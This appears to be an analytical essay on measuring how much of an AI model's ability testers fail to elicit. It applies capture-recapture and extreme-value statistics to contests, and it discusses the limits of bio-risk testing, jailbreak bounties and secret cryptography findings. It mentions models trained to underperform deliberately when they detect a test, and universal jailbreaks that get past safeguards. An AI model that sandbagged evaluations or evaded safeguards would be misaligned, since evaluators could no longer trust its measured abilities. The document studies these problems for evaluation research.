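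A password-locked model has a complete, well-practised ability that it shows only when one condition is met. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be less prominent inside a model, which would make them harder to bring out. In a small experiment, they found that models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, though all of them eventually unlocked.

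Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found a similar problem with hidden traits. They used seven training methods to plant harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each trait about equally often. How often the search tools found the trait still varied widely with the training method. One tool identified it in 41% of attempts on directly trained models but only 16% on models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. A high detection rate may therefore mostly reflect how the experimenters planted the trait.

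Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to fail whenever it recognised a test, without any password, and their method recovered 99% of the performance gap. But prompted underperformance and password locks had almost unrelated directions inside the model, so a tester can't simply reuse the correction for one on the other.

Ordinary under-elicitation often has causes other than suppression. GPT-4 Turbo scored badly on Meta's memory-error tests partly because it had no debugger, and one correct example would not have given it one. Greenblatt and colleagues say their experiments don't measure the gains from tools or scaffolds. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that fine-tuning on human examples can fail when a model's best strategy differs from a person's. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times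 as often as the human participants did, so training them to copy the humans might have made them worse.

Experimenters could measure the detection rate for such failures by using a real one. When Carlini told the Princeton team that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench in another scaffold, the team could have kept this private for a month and asked ten outside groups to improve on the published 42%. The number of groups that got near 78%, the score in the other scaffold, would have shown how often an independent team finds an ordinary missed ability.

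## What the spread between teams says about remaining headroom

The experimenters in the auditing games knew what there was to find, but in an ordinary comparison nobody does, so the teams' results are the only evidence about headroom. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed, as do seismologists when they estimate how large an earthquake could be. Statisticians have given them formulas simple enough to work by hand. These formulas can also be applied to teams of AI testers, but their assumptions fit such teams badly, and the most serious errors make headroom look smaller than it is.

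### What a spread can show

Call the best score that anyone could elicit from a model on a test its ceiling, C. Each team then scores

scoreᵢ = C − shortfallᵢ

where no shortfall is below zero, as long as luck and cheating play no part. This differs from the classical theory of human testing that Jo and Wilson start from, in which a score is the true ability plus an error that averages zero. If errors average zero, the mean of many scores is the best estimate of ability. If every error is a shortfall, the mean is too low and the top score is the closest to the truth.

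If three teams score 40%, 55% and 60%, the spread is 20 points whether the highest score the model could reach is 62% or 95%. The headroom above the best team is 2 points in the first case and 35 in the second. Estimating headroom from the spread therefore requires an assumption about how teams' shortfalls are distributed, and the scores alone can't supply it.

A wide spread between teams testing the same model shows that method matters and that the weaker teams under-elicited. Method also matters outside AI. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, and 20 teams found a statistically significant effect. Nobody could tell which team was right, so picking the highest estimate would have been cherry-picking.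 By contrast, a tester who finds a working exploit or a captured flag can safely keep the highest score, because the success shows that the model can do it. But in both cases, a fault common to every team, such as a bad dataset or a blind spot, shifts all the results together and leaves the spread unchanged.

A narrow spread may mean that the teams have reached a real ceiling, that they used much the same method, or that the test is saturated. In AI vs. Humans, four agents finished with 19 of 20 challenges solved, so their narrow spread mostly reflects saturation. In the third AIMO contest, many teams adapted the same public code for the same model, and even the leading score fell short of what the model could do with more attempts. A reader can recognise saturation from the scores and a shared method from the teams' descriptions. To conclude that the ceiling is real, the reader has to rule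 out both. A shared method is hard to rule out completely, because teams with quite different software may all have overlooked the same idea.

### An estimate from the two best scores

In 1964 the statisticians Robson and Whitlock proposed a way to estimate the upper end of a range from the largest observations. Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology*, give the formulas. In terms of scores, they are:

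- estimated ceiling = best score + (best − second best)
- one-sided 95% limit = best score + 19 × (best − second best)

If scores are scattered evenly just below the ceiling, the unseen gap between the best score and the ceiling is typically about as large as the visible gap between the best two scores, but it can easily be larger. The chance that the unseen gap is more than *r* times the visible one is 1/(1 + *r*). This is one half when *r* is 1 and one in twenty when *r* is 19, which is where the 19 comes from.

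Assuming an even scatter is generous, because getting close to a model's ceiling is usually hard, so there may be fewer teams at scores near it. Beirlant and colleagues also give a more general formula, published by Cooke in 1979, that allows for this. If the density of teams falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, the multiplier for the 95% limit rises from 19 to about 38.

Beirlant and colleagues applied the method to earthquakes caused by gas extraction at Groningen in the Netherlands, the largest of which had a recorded magnitude of 3.6. The formula gave an estimated maximum of 3.7 and an upper limit of 4.5 at 90% confidence, where the multiplier is 9. Both figures are reasonably close to the recorded maximum because the two largest of the 250 earthquakes had similar magnitudes, but few AI comparisons have 250 independent entrants.

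The method's weakness is that its result depends on a single gap between sightings. EDE's *Estimating extinction dates from sighting records*, a guide to a software package, gives the example of an invented species whose last two sightings were in 1933 and 1936. Multiplying the three-year gap by 19 and adding the result to 1936 gives a limit of 1993, while a method that uses all 17 sighting dates gives 1944. The guide recommends treating the Robson and Whitlock figure as a sanity check.

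At AI vs. Humans, one of Palisade's two contests, the best two scores were both 19. The gap is zero, so the formula puts both the estimated ceiling and the 95% limit at 19, which would mean that no headroom remained. That certainty comes from counting scores in whole challenges, which can produce ties. Rounding earthquake magnitudes to one decimal place causes a similar problem, and Beirlant and colleagues broke the ties by adding small random amounts to repeated values. Doing the same to the four scores of 19, with amounts of up to half a challenge either way, gives an average limit of about 23, although the test had only 20 challenges. The scores therefore leave open whether AI could have solved the last challenge, and they provide no evidence about harder ones.

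At Cyber Apocalypse the best two scores were 20 and 5 out of 62. The estimate is 20 + 15 = 35, and the 95% limit is 20 + 19 × 15 = 305, almost five times the number of challenges. Any limit with more than about 74% confidence is above 62, so it rules out no possible score. Even the estimate of 35 is hard to defend, because the gap of 15 mostly reflects the poor match between Palisade's software and the contest, which is unrelated to how close the winner came to its own ceiling.

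### An estimate from which tasks each team solved

Total scores don't show how much the tasks solved by different teams overlap. If two teams solve 60 and 50 tasks on a 100-task test, the second team's 50 may all be tasks the first also solved, or they may include 40 that the first missed. The union score, the share of tasks solved by at least one team, is 60% in the first case and 100% in the second.

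Four of the contests described earlier give enough detail to compare the best entrant with the union.

| Contest | Best AI entrant | Solved by at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| NeuroGrid | 32 | 33 | 36 |
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws found | at most 43 | 54 | 63 |
| First Proof, October 2026 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The difference is large only in the AI Cyber Challenge, whose teams had built their systems separately. In most of these contests the entrants also used different models, so not all of the extra tasks represent headroom in any one model.

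The union is still only what somebody found. To estimate what nobody found, biologists use capture-recapture. They catch and mark *a* animals, release them, later catch *b* animals, and count the *m* that carry a mark. If the second catch is independent of the first, the share of marked animals that they catch again, *m*/*a*, should be about the same as the share of the whole population in the second catch, *b*/*N*. Rearranging gives

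N = ab/m

For two teams, *a* and *b* are the numbers of tasks each solved, *m* is the number both solved, and *N* is the estimated number of reachable tasks, which are those the model could solve with methods like theirs. If the teams solved 60 and 50 of 100 tasks, *N* depends only on *m*.

| Solved by both | Solved by at least one | Estimated reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 45 | 65 | 67 |
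| 30 | 80 | 100 |
| 20 | 90 | 150 |

With an overlap of 45 tasks, the second team mostly solved what the first had already solved, which suggests that little is left to find. With an overlap of 30, the second team solved half of the first team's tasks, so it probably solved about half of all reachable tasks, which puts the total at about 100. Robson and Whitlock's method gives an estimate of 70 and a limit of 250 in every row because the two best scores don't change.

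An impossible estimate, such as 150 on a test with 100 tasks, means that the two teams solved fewer of the same tasks than independent teams would have, perhaps because one was good at web attacks and the other at cryptography. A third team with a different speciality might then solve additional tasks, but the formula can't be used to estimate how many.

These estimates also have sampling error. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) mentions Chapman's version of the estimator, which corrects for small counts. With its usual variance, this version gives 95% intervals of about 65 to 70 reachable tasks for the overlap of 45 and about 84 to 115 for the overlap of 30. An organiser with 100 tasks and two teams could therefore tell these cases apart if the teams were independent.

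In a small contest, one or two tasks can change the estimate from no headroom to a great deal. Petrov and Volkov report how many challenges each agent solved at Cyber Apocalypse, but not which ones. If the winner's 20 solved challenges included all five that Palisade's best agent solved, the estimate is 20. If they included three of the five, it is 33, and if they included only one, it is 100.

### Chao's lower bound for several teams

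With more than two teams, the most informative tasks are the ones that very few teams solved. If many tasks were each solved by only one team, there are probably others that every team narrowly missed. The search looks nearly complete when every solved task was solved by several teams.

Anne Chao turned this into a formula in 1987, and Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, review it and its later extensions. With *T* teams, *S* tasks solved by at least one of them, Q₁ tasks solved by exactly one and Q₂ by exactly two, the number of reachable tasks is at least

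S + ((T − 1)/T) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

Suppose five teams try a test of 100 tasks. Between them, they solve 70, including 12 that only one team solves and nine that exactly two solve. The bound adds 0.8 × 144/18 = 6.4 tasks, for a total of about 76. Chao and Colwell's formula for a 95% confidence interval gives roughly 72 to 95, so the estimate from five teams is quite uncertain even if every assumption holds.

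A sponsor deciding whether to hire a sixth team can estimate how many new tasks it would solve as Q₁/T, here 12/5 or 2.4. Removing any one team shrinks the union by the number of tasks that only that team solved. That number averages 2.4 across the five teams, so a typical fifth team added 2.4 tasks to the other four's total. A sixth will probably add a little less, since fewer tasks are left to find, and the more exact formula in Chao and Colwell gives about 1.7. By the same method, it would take two or three more teams to find half of the 6.4 missing tasks and about seven to find 90% of them.

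Forecasts like these become less reliable the further they extrapolate. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) reports that a related formula for predicting new discoveries works well until the extra sample is as large as the original, and can become unstable beyond that. Results from five teams might therefore support a forecast about the next five, but the many users who try a model after its release are far outside that range.

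The forecast also assumes that the next team resembles the earlier ones. Chao and Colwell's model gives each task a fixed chance of being solved by any team drawn at random from the same pool. A team that arrives six months later with a new scaffold comes from a different pool, as does a government with a thousand times the budget. At best, these formulas estimate what more teams of the same kind would find, which can be far below what the AI model could do.

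### Easy tasks, lucky runs and different models

Differences in task difficulty are enough to make *N* = *ab*/*m* too low, because easy tasks increase the overlap between teams. Suppose a test has 40 tasks that every team solves, 50 that each team has a 40% chance of solving, and 10 that are impossible, so 90 tasks are reachable. Two teams will each solve about 60, with an overlap of about 48, and the formula gives 60 × 60/48 = 75.

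Splitting the test by difficulty corrects this. On the 50 harder tasks, each team solves 20, with eight in common, so the estimate is 20 × 20/8 = 50. Adding the 40 easy tasks gives the correct total of 90. Hacking contests often record how long people took on each challenge, so an organiser could use those times to make the split before looking at the AI results.

Chao's bound avoids most of this error when there are several teams, since a task that all five solve is in neither Q₁ nor Q₂. It still misses many tasks that are very hard but possible. Suppose each team instead has a 2% chance of solving each of the ten impossible tasks in the same test. After five teams, about 13 reachable tasks will remain unsolved, and the bound will typically add only four or five. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns that the bound severely underestimates the total when some items are much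 easier to find than others. Tasks that only one team in fifty can get a model to do may matter most to a tester worried about dangerous abilities.

Luck has the opposite effect. Ten teams with identical methods and one run each will usually solve more tasks between them than any one of them does, just as one team would in ten runs. This raises the union score and makes it look as if the teams brought out different abilities. In Liu and Han's experiment, a plain rerun changed the outcome of as many tasks as a new scaffold did, which suggests that this effect is common.

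False successes, such as guessed flags, memorised answers and grading mistakes, distort the estimate more because they mostly add tasks that only one team appears to have solved. If six of the 12 such tasks in the five-team example were guesses, the true union is 64, and halving Q₁ cuts the bound's estimate of missing tasks to a quarter, from 6.4 to 1.6.

Luck also distorts estimates based on totals. Nitarach's identical submissions to the third AIMO contest had scores spread over eight points. If they had come from separate teams, a reader could have mistaken that spread for differences in skill. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, note that having more entrants makes it more likely that someone will solve the contest's problem, but that hundreds of submissions weaken the statistical evidence for any one of them, because some will do well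 by chance.

When teams use different models, the formulas no longer estimate headroom. If one team solves a task with GPT-6 Astra and another fails it with Claude, the reason may only be that the models differ. The union of solved tasks shows what someone with access to both models could do, but not that either model has an ability its testers missed.

### When teams fail on the same tasks

All of these estimates depend on the teams failing independently, at least among tasks of similar difficulty. Engineers tested a similar assumption decades ago. They hoped to make software safer by having several people write the same program separately and using the majority output, which is nearly always right if the versions fail on different inputs.

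In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program for a simplified missile-defence calculation, working from the same specification and without communicating. They ran every version on a million random inputs. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few types of mistake, mainly in certain geometric calculations, because the programmers found the same parts of the problem hard.

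Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening failed together on 429 of the million inputs. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together on about 115. Most of the errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

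*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less voting helps when programs fail together, using 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among three or five programs gained only 43% or 44% of the reliability that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%.

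That last result makes headroom harder to measure. A comparison between teams has to hold the model constant, or it measures differences between models, but programs from the same model fail together the most. The experiment varied only the prompt and the programming language within each model, and neither mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Elicitation teams can also change tools, budgets and training, so their failures may be less alike, though nobody has measured by how much.

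Nogueira and colleagues' test for independence also exposes the central problem with capture-recapture. If two teams independently fail F₁ and F₂ of T tasks, the number they both fail should be about F₁F₂/T. In the earlier example, the teams solved 60 and 50 of 100 tasks, with an overlap of 45. They therefore failed 40 and 50, and if they were independent, they would both have failed about 20 of the same tasks. They both failed 35, far more than chance would explain.

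One explanation is that about a third of the tasks are beyond the model and the teams were independent on the rest, as the estimate of 67 assumes. The other is that the model could do all 100 tasks and both teams had the same blind spots, like Knight and Leveson's programmers. Both explanations would produce the same counts. More tasks would make the counts more precise but wouldn't help choose between the explanations, because they differ in what they assume about the teams.

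A faulty grader produces the same pattern. If the 35 CORE-Bench tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved in Claude Code included all 19 that it solved in CORE-Agent, capture-recapture estimates a ceiling of 35. But corrected grading raised the Claude Code score to 42. Tasks on which the grader rejected correct answers would have looked unsolvable no matter how many teams tried them.

Theodoro's experiments show how badly shared gaps can mislead, in a setting where the true count is known. The aim was to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of its logs. In the main experiment, Theodoro repeatedly interrupted the software that carried two of the logs, so both lost records at the same time. With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of a different kind, the final state of the system, raised that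 to 269. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with the data.)

The width of the interval doesn't reveal these failures. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't reveal. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. A tight estimate of a model's ceiling from five similar teams could be wrong in the same way. A sixth team that works differently would help more than another similar one, as the blind auditing games also suggest.

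Extra teams can help even when their failures are correlated. When Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the groups averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. A second team of testers will often find something the first missed. But if the second team finds little, we can't conclude that little is left, because both teams may have missed the same things.

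### How researchers have used these estimators on AI

Software testers have used Chao's formula for years. *STADS* (2018) treats each automatically generated test input as a sample and estimates how many program behaviours the tests have yet to reach. The formula suits software testing much better than it suits comparing teams, because a computer can generate a huge number of inputs by the same process.

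The closest application to capability testing is KnowSum, a method that Li, Xin and colleagues describe in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025). They asked language models to name 20 mathematical theorems, repeated the request 30,000 times, checked the answers against reference sites and merged different names for the same theorem. They then used the number of theorems that came up only a few times to estimate how many more would appear with 100 times as many answers. GPT-3.5 had named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189).

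The KnowSum paper concludes that models typically express 20–50% of what they know, but 21 of its 36 estimates for theorems and diseases are above 50%. The estimates also apply only to one fixed prompt. They cover what a model would list after millions more identical requests, but not what it would list if asked for theorems in a particular branch of mathematics. In a competition, this corresponds to the gain from more attempts by the same team.

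Other uses of capture-recapture are less closely related. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) uses its formulas to score machine-written text, and *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) estimates how many companies and websites a chatbot would mention if asked repeatedly. Theodoro cites a study that used several AI judges to estimate the number of labelling errors in this way. Its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count. None of this work treats separate elicitation teams as the samples and the tasks they solved as the items captured. The method is old and the arithmetic takes minutes, so the obstacle is probably that contests rarely publish suitable data.

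### What a comparison has to record

To estimate headroom, an organiser should have every team use the same version of the same model, hosted by the same company, and publish which tasks each team solved in each run. Petrov and Volkov put the data from their contests online, which is more than most organisers do, but the models behind many of the entries are unknown. Even a full list of solved challenges therefore couldn't separate the effect of elicitation from the effect of model choice.

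Measuring what a second team adds requires repeated runs by the first team as a baseline. If the first team's second run solves four tasks that its first run missed, and one run by a second team solves 15 that the first run missed, about 11 of those 15 are probably due to the different method. Without the repeat, all 15 would look like the benefit of a new team. When a team solves a task only once, someone should also read the transcript to check that the agent really solved it, because the estimates depend heavily on such tasks.

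A failure means little if nobody tried hard. EDE's guide to extinction dates gives the example of a species last sighted in 1936. A test that assumes people searched equally hard every year rules out its survival by 1940, but one that allows for the search having tailed off can't rule it out even by 2000. For AI teams, the equivalent record of effort is staff hours, computing cost, number of attempts and time limit. CAI stopped early at Cyber Apocalypse, so it may never have properly tried some of its 42 unsolved challenges.

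The last thing to record is whether the teams used the same public code, got advice from the developer, or could all see a leaderboard. Stolovitzky and colleagues point out that combining a crowd's answers works well only if the teams are relatively independent. Five teams that adapted the same notebook are closer to one team with five runs, so an organiser who counts them as five will overstate how thorough the search has been.

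## Why open competitions cannot easily test dangerous abilities

To let others estimate headroom, an organiser has to publish the tasks, each team's results and enough about the methods to show whether the teams worked independently. This is harmless for a mathematics contest, but if the contest tested how far AI could help someone make a biological weapon, the same information could help someone make one. Yet under-elicitation matters most for abilities like this, because developers use the scores to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be.

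### What would go wrong

A contest on biological weapons could copy the format of AI vs. Humans, with open entry, a prize, a live scoreboard and published methods. Its tasks would be useful only if they covered steps where people trying to make such weapons get stuck, so the task list alone would reveal those steps. The winning entries would be more dangerous because they would show how to get an AI past them. Hidden test sets like Kaggle's could keep the tasks secret, but other teams would still need to see a winning method to check it.

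Scoring entries would also give entrants expert feedback. A novice usually can't tell whether a plausible answer from a chatbot is right, but could find out from the score. The organiser would therefore have to vet everyone who received scores. That is possible for 20 people but much harder for a competition like Cyber Apocalypse, which thousands of teams entered.

Laws and contracts are also obstacles. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons, many countries make it a crime, and AI companies' terms of use forbid customers to work on them. Hacking contests avoid this problem because the organiser owns the target computers and can permit entrants to attack them, whereas nobody can give entrants permission to develop a biological weapon.

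Even with willing and trustworthy entrants, the scores would be hard to interpret. Public models refuse dangerous requests, so an entrant's result depends on two things:

success rate = share of requests the safeguards let through × share of those the model gets right

If safeguards block hard and easy questions equally often, a model that could answer 80% of the questions but blocks three-quarters of the requests scores 20%, the same as a model with no safeguards that can answer only 20%. Entrants could raise their scores just by getting past the safeguards, and the organiser would then be paying people to develop methods of misuse.

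A helpful-only model would remove the first term, but developers don't give the public access to one. Entrants could instead use an open model and remove its safeguards. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that no method reliably prevents this once people have the model's weights. But a contest limited to open models would understate what the best closed models can do, as the second AIMO contest did.

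Finally, organizers can confirm that a hacking challenge is solved by checking the flag, but they have no safe way to confirm that a laboratory plan would work. Experts can judge whether it looks sound, but they may reject an unusual plan that would work or accept a conventional one that would fail. The only sure test is to carry out the plan, which would create the danger the contest was supposed to measure. This difficulty limits attackers too, since someone with ten laboratory plans still has to find out which one works.

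### Bounties for getting past safeguards

Developers do pay outsiders to test their models in biology, but mostly for the narrower task of finding a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that makes a model answer every question in a set it should refuse. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten levels of biological and chemical questions for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to clear all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts.

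The following April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and kept the top prize at $25,000. Entrants had to start from a clean chat and avoid setting off the moderation system. OpenAI invited a vetted list of testers and reviewed applications from others. A confidentiality agreement covered the prompts, the model's answers, the findings and all communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000, without announcing any results from earlier rounds. It may have raised the prize because nobody had won, because winning had become harder, or because it wanted more experienced entrants.

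These programmes test whether safeguards hold. OpenAI chooses the questions, so it learns from a winning prompt that its safeguards failed, but probably learns nothing new about the model's knowledge of biology. A prompt that gets past the safeguards recovers an ability the developer has suppressed, much as the password does in a password-locked model. Someone trying to find the limits of the model's abilities would start with a version without safeguards and work on problems it can't yet solve.

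In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public contest of this kind, letting anyone try to get past new safeguards on eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, that four of them cleared all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and that it paid out $55,000. In an earlier trial, 183 invited people had spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype was stricter, so open entry doesn't explain all of the difference. Anthropic could open the contest to the public because it only had to check whether the model had answered, not whether the answers worked. Its next bounty, that May, was by invitation.

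### Harmless substitutes

To measure ability rather than safeguards, testers usually replace the dangerous task with a proxy, a harmless task that needs similar skills. A proxy for work with a dangerous virus might be growing ordinary cells or handling a harmless virus. Testers can then check success directly and publish more of what they find.

The weakness of using a proxy task is that performance on it may not predict performance on the dangerous task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring how similar tasks are along several dimensions, then checking that performance on a proxy predicts performance on other tasks of known similarity. They suggest an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example of an acceptable standard, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 and could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Even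 a proxy that passes every such check may fail to predict performance on the dangerous task, and nobody can ethically run that task to find out.

A contest that uses harmless proxy tasks could be open to the public if the methods it rewarded were also harmless, but this is hard to guarantee. A scaffold that makes an AI much better at planning experiments with a harmless virus would probably also help with a dangerous one, so the organiser might have to keep the winning methods secret.

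### Trials with people

Another approach measures how much a model helps a person. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI on its own, and people with the AI. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked. The ratio does not show how many more people succeed with AI. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5, but a rise from 20% to 60% gives a ratio of only 3, even though ten times as many extra people succeed.

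Anthropic used this ratio in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% of the available marks, while those who also had the model without its safeguards averaged 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise existing uplift studies, including Anthropic's, for small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. Scores on written plans also don't show how much of the advantage would carry over to laboratory work.

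*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. This is good evidence against a very large effect, because with groups of that size a fivefold rise from 6.6% would almost certainly have been statistically significant. But a doubling would have gone undetected about 70% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues want such trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern, since missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

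A trial with novices is also a weak test of elicitation, because the novices do the eliciting. RAND's participants gained little from using AI as a chatbot, but newer models working as agents later solved the same hacking challenges quickly. A laboratory trial could similarly go out of date before its results appear. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting new models' uplift from their benchmark scores and repeating the trial when the forecast looks worrying. But if poor elicitation makes those scores too low, the forecast will be too low as well.

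### Worst-case training and closed teams

A developer can also attack its own model. Before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a private copy to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. The trained copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level. Outside experts reviewed the method and suggested changes. This kind of training tests the upper limit of a model's abilities much better than a jailbreak bounty does, because the developer removes the refusals and then tries to add ability.

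Outside review can reveal an obvious omission, but it doesn't produce a second score. The reviewers' advice may also go out of date, since people can apply methods invented years later to weights they have already downloaded. Seger and colleagues describe releasing a model's weights as irreversible.

A second score would have to come from another vetted team. A sponsor could give five such teams the same helpful-only model and the same proxy tasks on secure computers, keep their work separate until the deadline, then compare what each had solved. It could publish the number of teams, the hours they worked, the spread of their scores and the union score, while keeping the tasks and methods secret. The joint US and UK tests of 2024 were close to this design, but each institute mostly used its own tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that much closed testing is reported only in a short summary,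 from which nobody could reproduce the work. Publishing these numbers wouldn't make the work reproducible, but it would show readers how thorough the search had been.

Vetting makes the entrants less varied. The organisers of a closed test choose people they already know, so they may miss strangers who would be useful. Most of the outside teams at AI vs. Humans entered without an invitation.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

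Late in 2026, two developers made discoveries of this sort without any contest. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, working separately on tests of unreleased models, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the flaws are mathematical, they had existed for as long as the methods themselves. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

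British officials had confirmed the core of this two days earlier, when Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the discovery concerned algorithms in current use but posed no immediate threat, and he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

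Outsiders have good grounds to believe that AI helped find something real. Two competing companies reported the discovery, the US government called for faster replacement of existing systems because of it, and Britain's cyber agency confirmed it. The British agency did not change its own timetable for replacing those systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional. The confirmations are not fully independent, however, because Whitehouse's agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. It referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

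CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the US government has disclosed whether the discoveries break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. The public record also does not show how much the human researchers contributed, what the search cost, or which algorithms the models attacked without success.

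Outsiders also cannot tell whether the companies found the same weaknesses, which would help them estimate how many more exist. Suppose each company found three. If they were the same three, the capture-recapture formula would suggest that similar searches would find few others. If only one was common to both, the estimate would be nine, four more than the five already known. Either estimate would be very rough with such small counts, and the two companies may have concentrated on the same well-known algorithms. But officials who have seen both sets of findings can at least compare them.

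Another set of results from the same weeks shows what publication adds. On 16 November, Anthropic sent several outside cryptographers its work on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the standards meant to resist future quantum computers. The work included a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice systems. Two weeks later, the cryptographers published the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They concluded that the attack was far from practical, since it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. They also reported Anthropic's unsuccessful searches, such as the one for better attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and counted some of these failures as evidence that the systems are secure.

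CIRG asked AI developers to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each. Comparing elicitation teams requires almost the same record. Only the companies and governments have that record for the secret findings.

Secrecy also caused confusion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that mixed messages from government and industry left even security experts struggling to judge the threat, while the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. The published attack on lattices and the secret findings became public in the same week, and many people could not tell them apart. The companies had to explain in their statement that the two were unrelated.

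### Proving a result without revealing the method

A zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that they have a result without revealing how they got it, is a partial alternative to trusting officials. In March 2026 Google used one to show that it had a method by which a future quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin among other things. This let others verify the claim without giving attackers a guide, according to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. The method needed about 1,175 logical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Earlier estimates were at least 20 times as high, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

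*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Trail of Bits then used bugs in Google's software to forge a valid-looking proof of a better result than Google's. Bischoff reports that one forged proof was for an attack that used none of a type of logical operation that any real attack needs. Google fixed the software, and its scientific claims were unaffected. As with the grading errors on CORE-Bench, the checker was less reliable than its designers thought.

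Bischoff writes that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, while *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) gives two months as the time to reproduce the designs. On either account, other researchers worked out the method quickly once they knew that the result existed and how good it was. A contest that kept its methods secret but published a leaderboard would reveal the same information.

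The technique might still suit some closed contests in cryptography or software security, where a program can check the answer. It can't help with laboratory plans, because no program can check whether they work. It would also have been awkward for the December findings, because Google's proof revealed which kind of cryptography its method could break, one of the facts Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to withhold.

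### Do public contests spread dangerous skill?

Critics argue that public elicitation contests are themselves capability work. A team that makes a model better at hacking has made a better hacking tool, whatever its motive, and the code stays available after the contest. Seger and colleagues made a similar argument about publishing models. They expected openness to help attackers more than defenders as models improved, because safety flaws take a long time to study and are often hard to fix, and nobody can make every user install the fixes.

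Defenders of the contests reply that attackers will do this work anyway, without publishing it, and that governments need to know what is possible. Anthropic and OpenAI made part of this argument in December, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But the argument supports doing the research, not publishing it. The two companies withheld their own methods from the same statement. A closed test could also show a government what a model can do.

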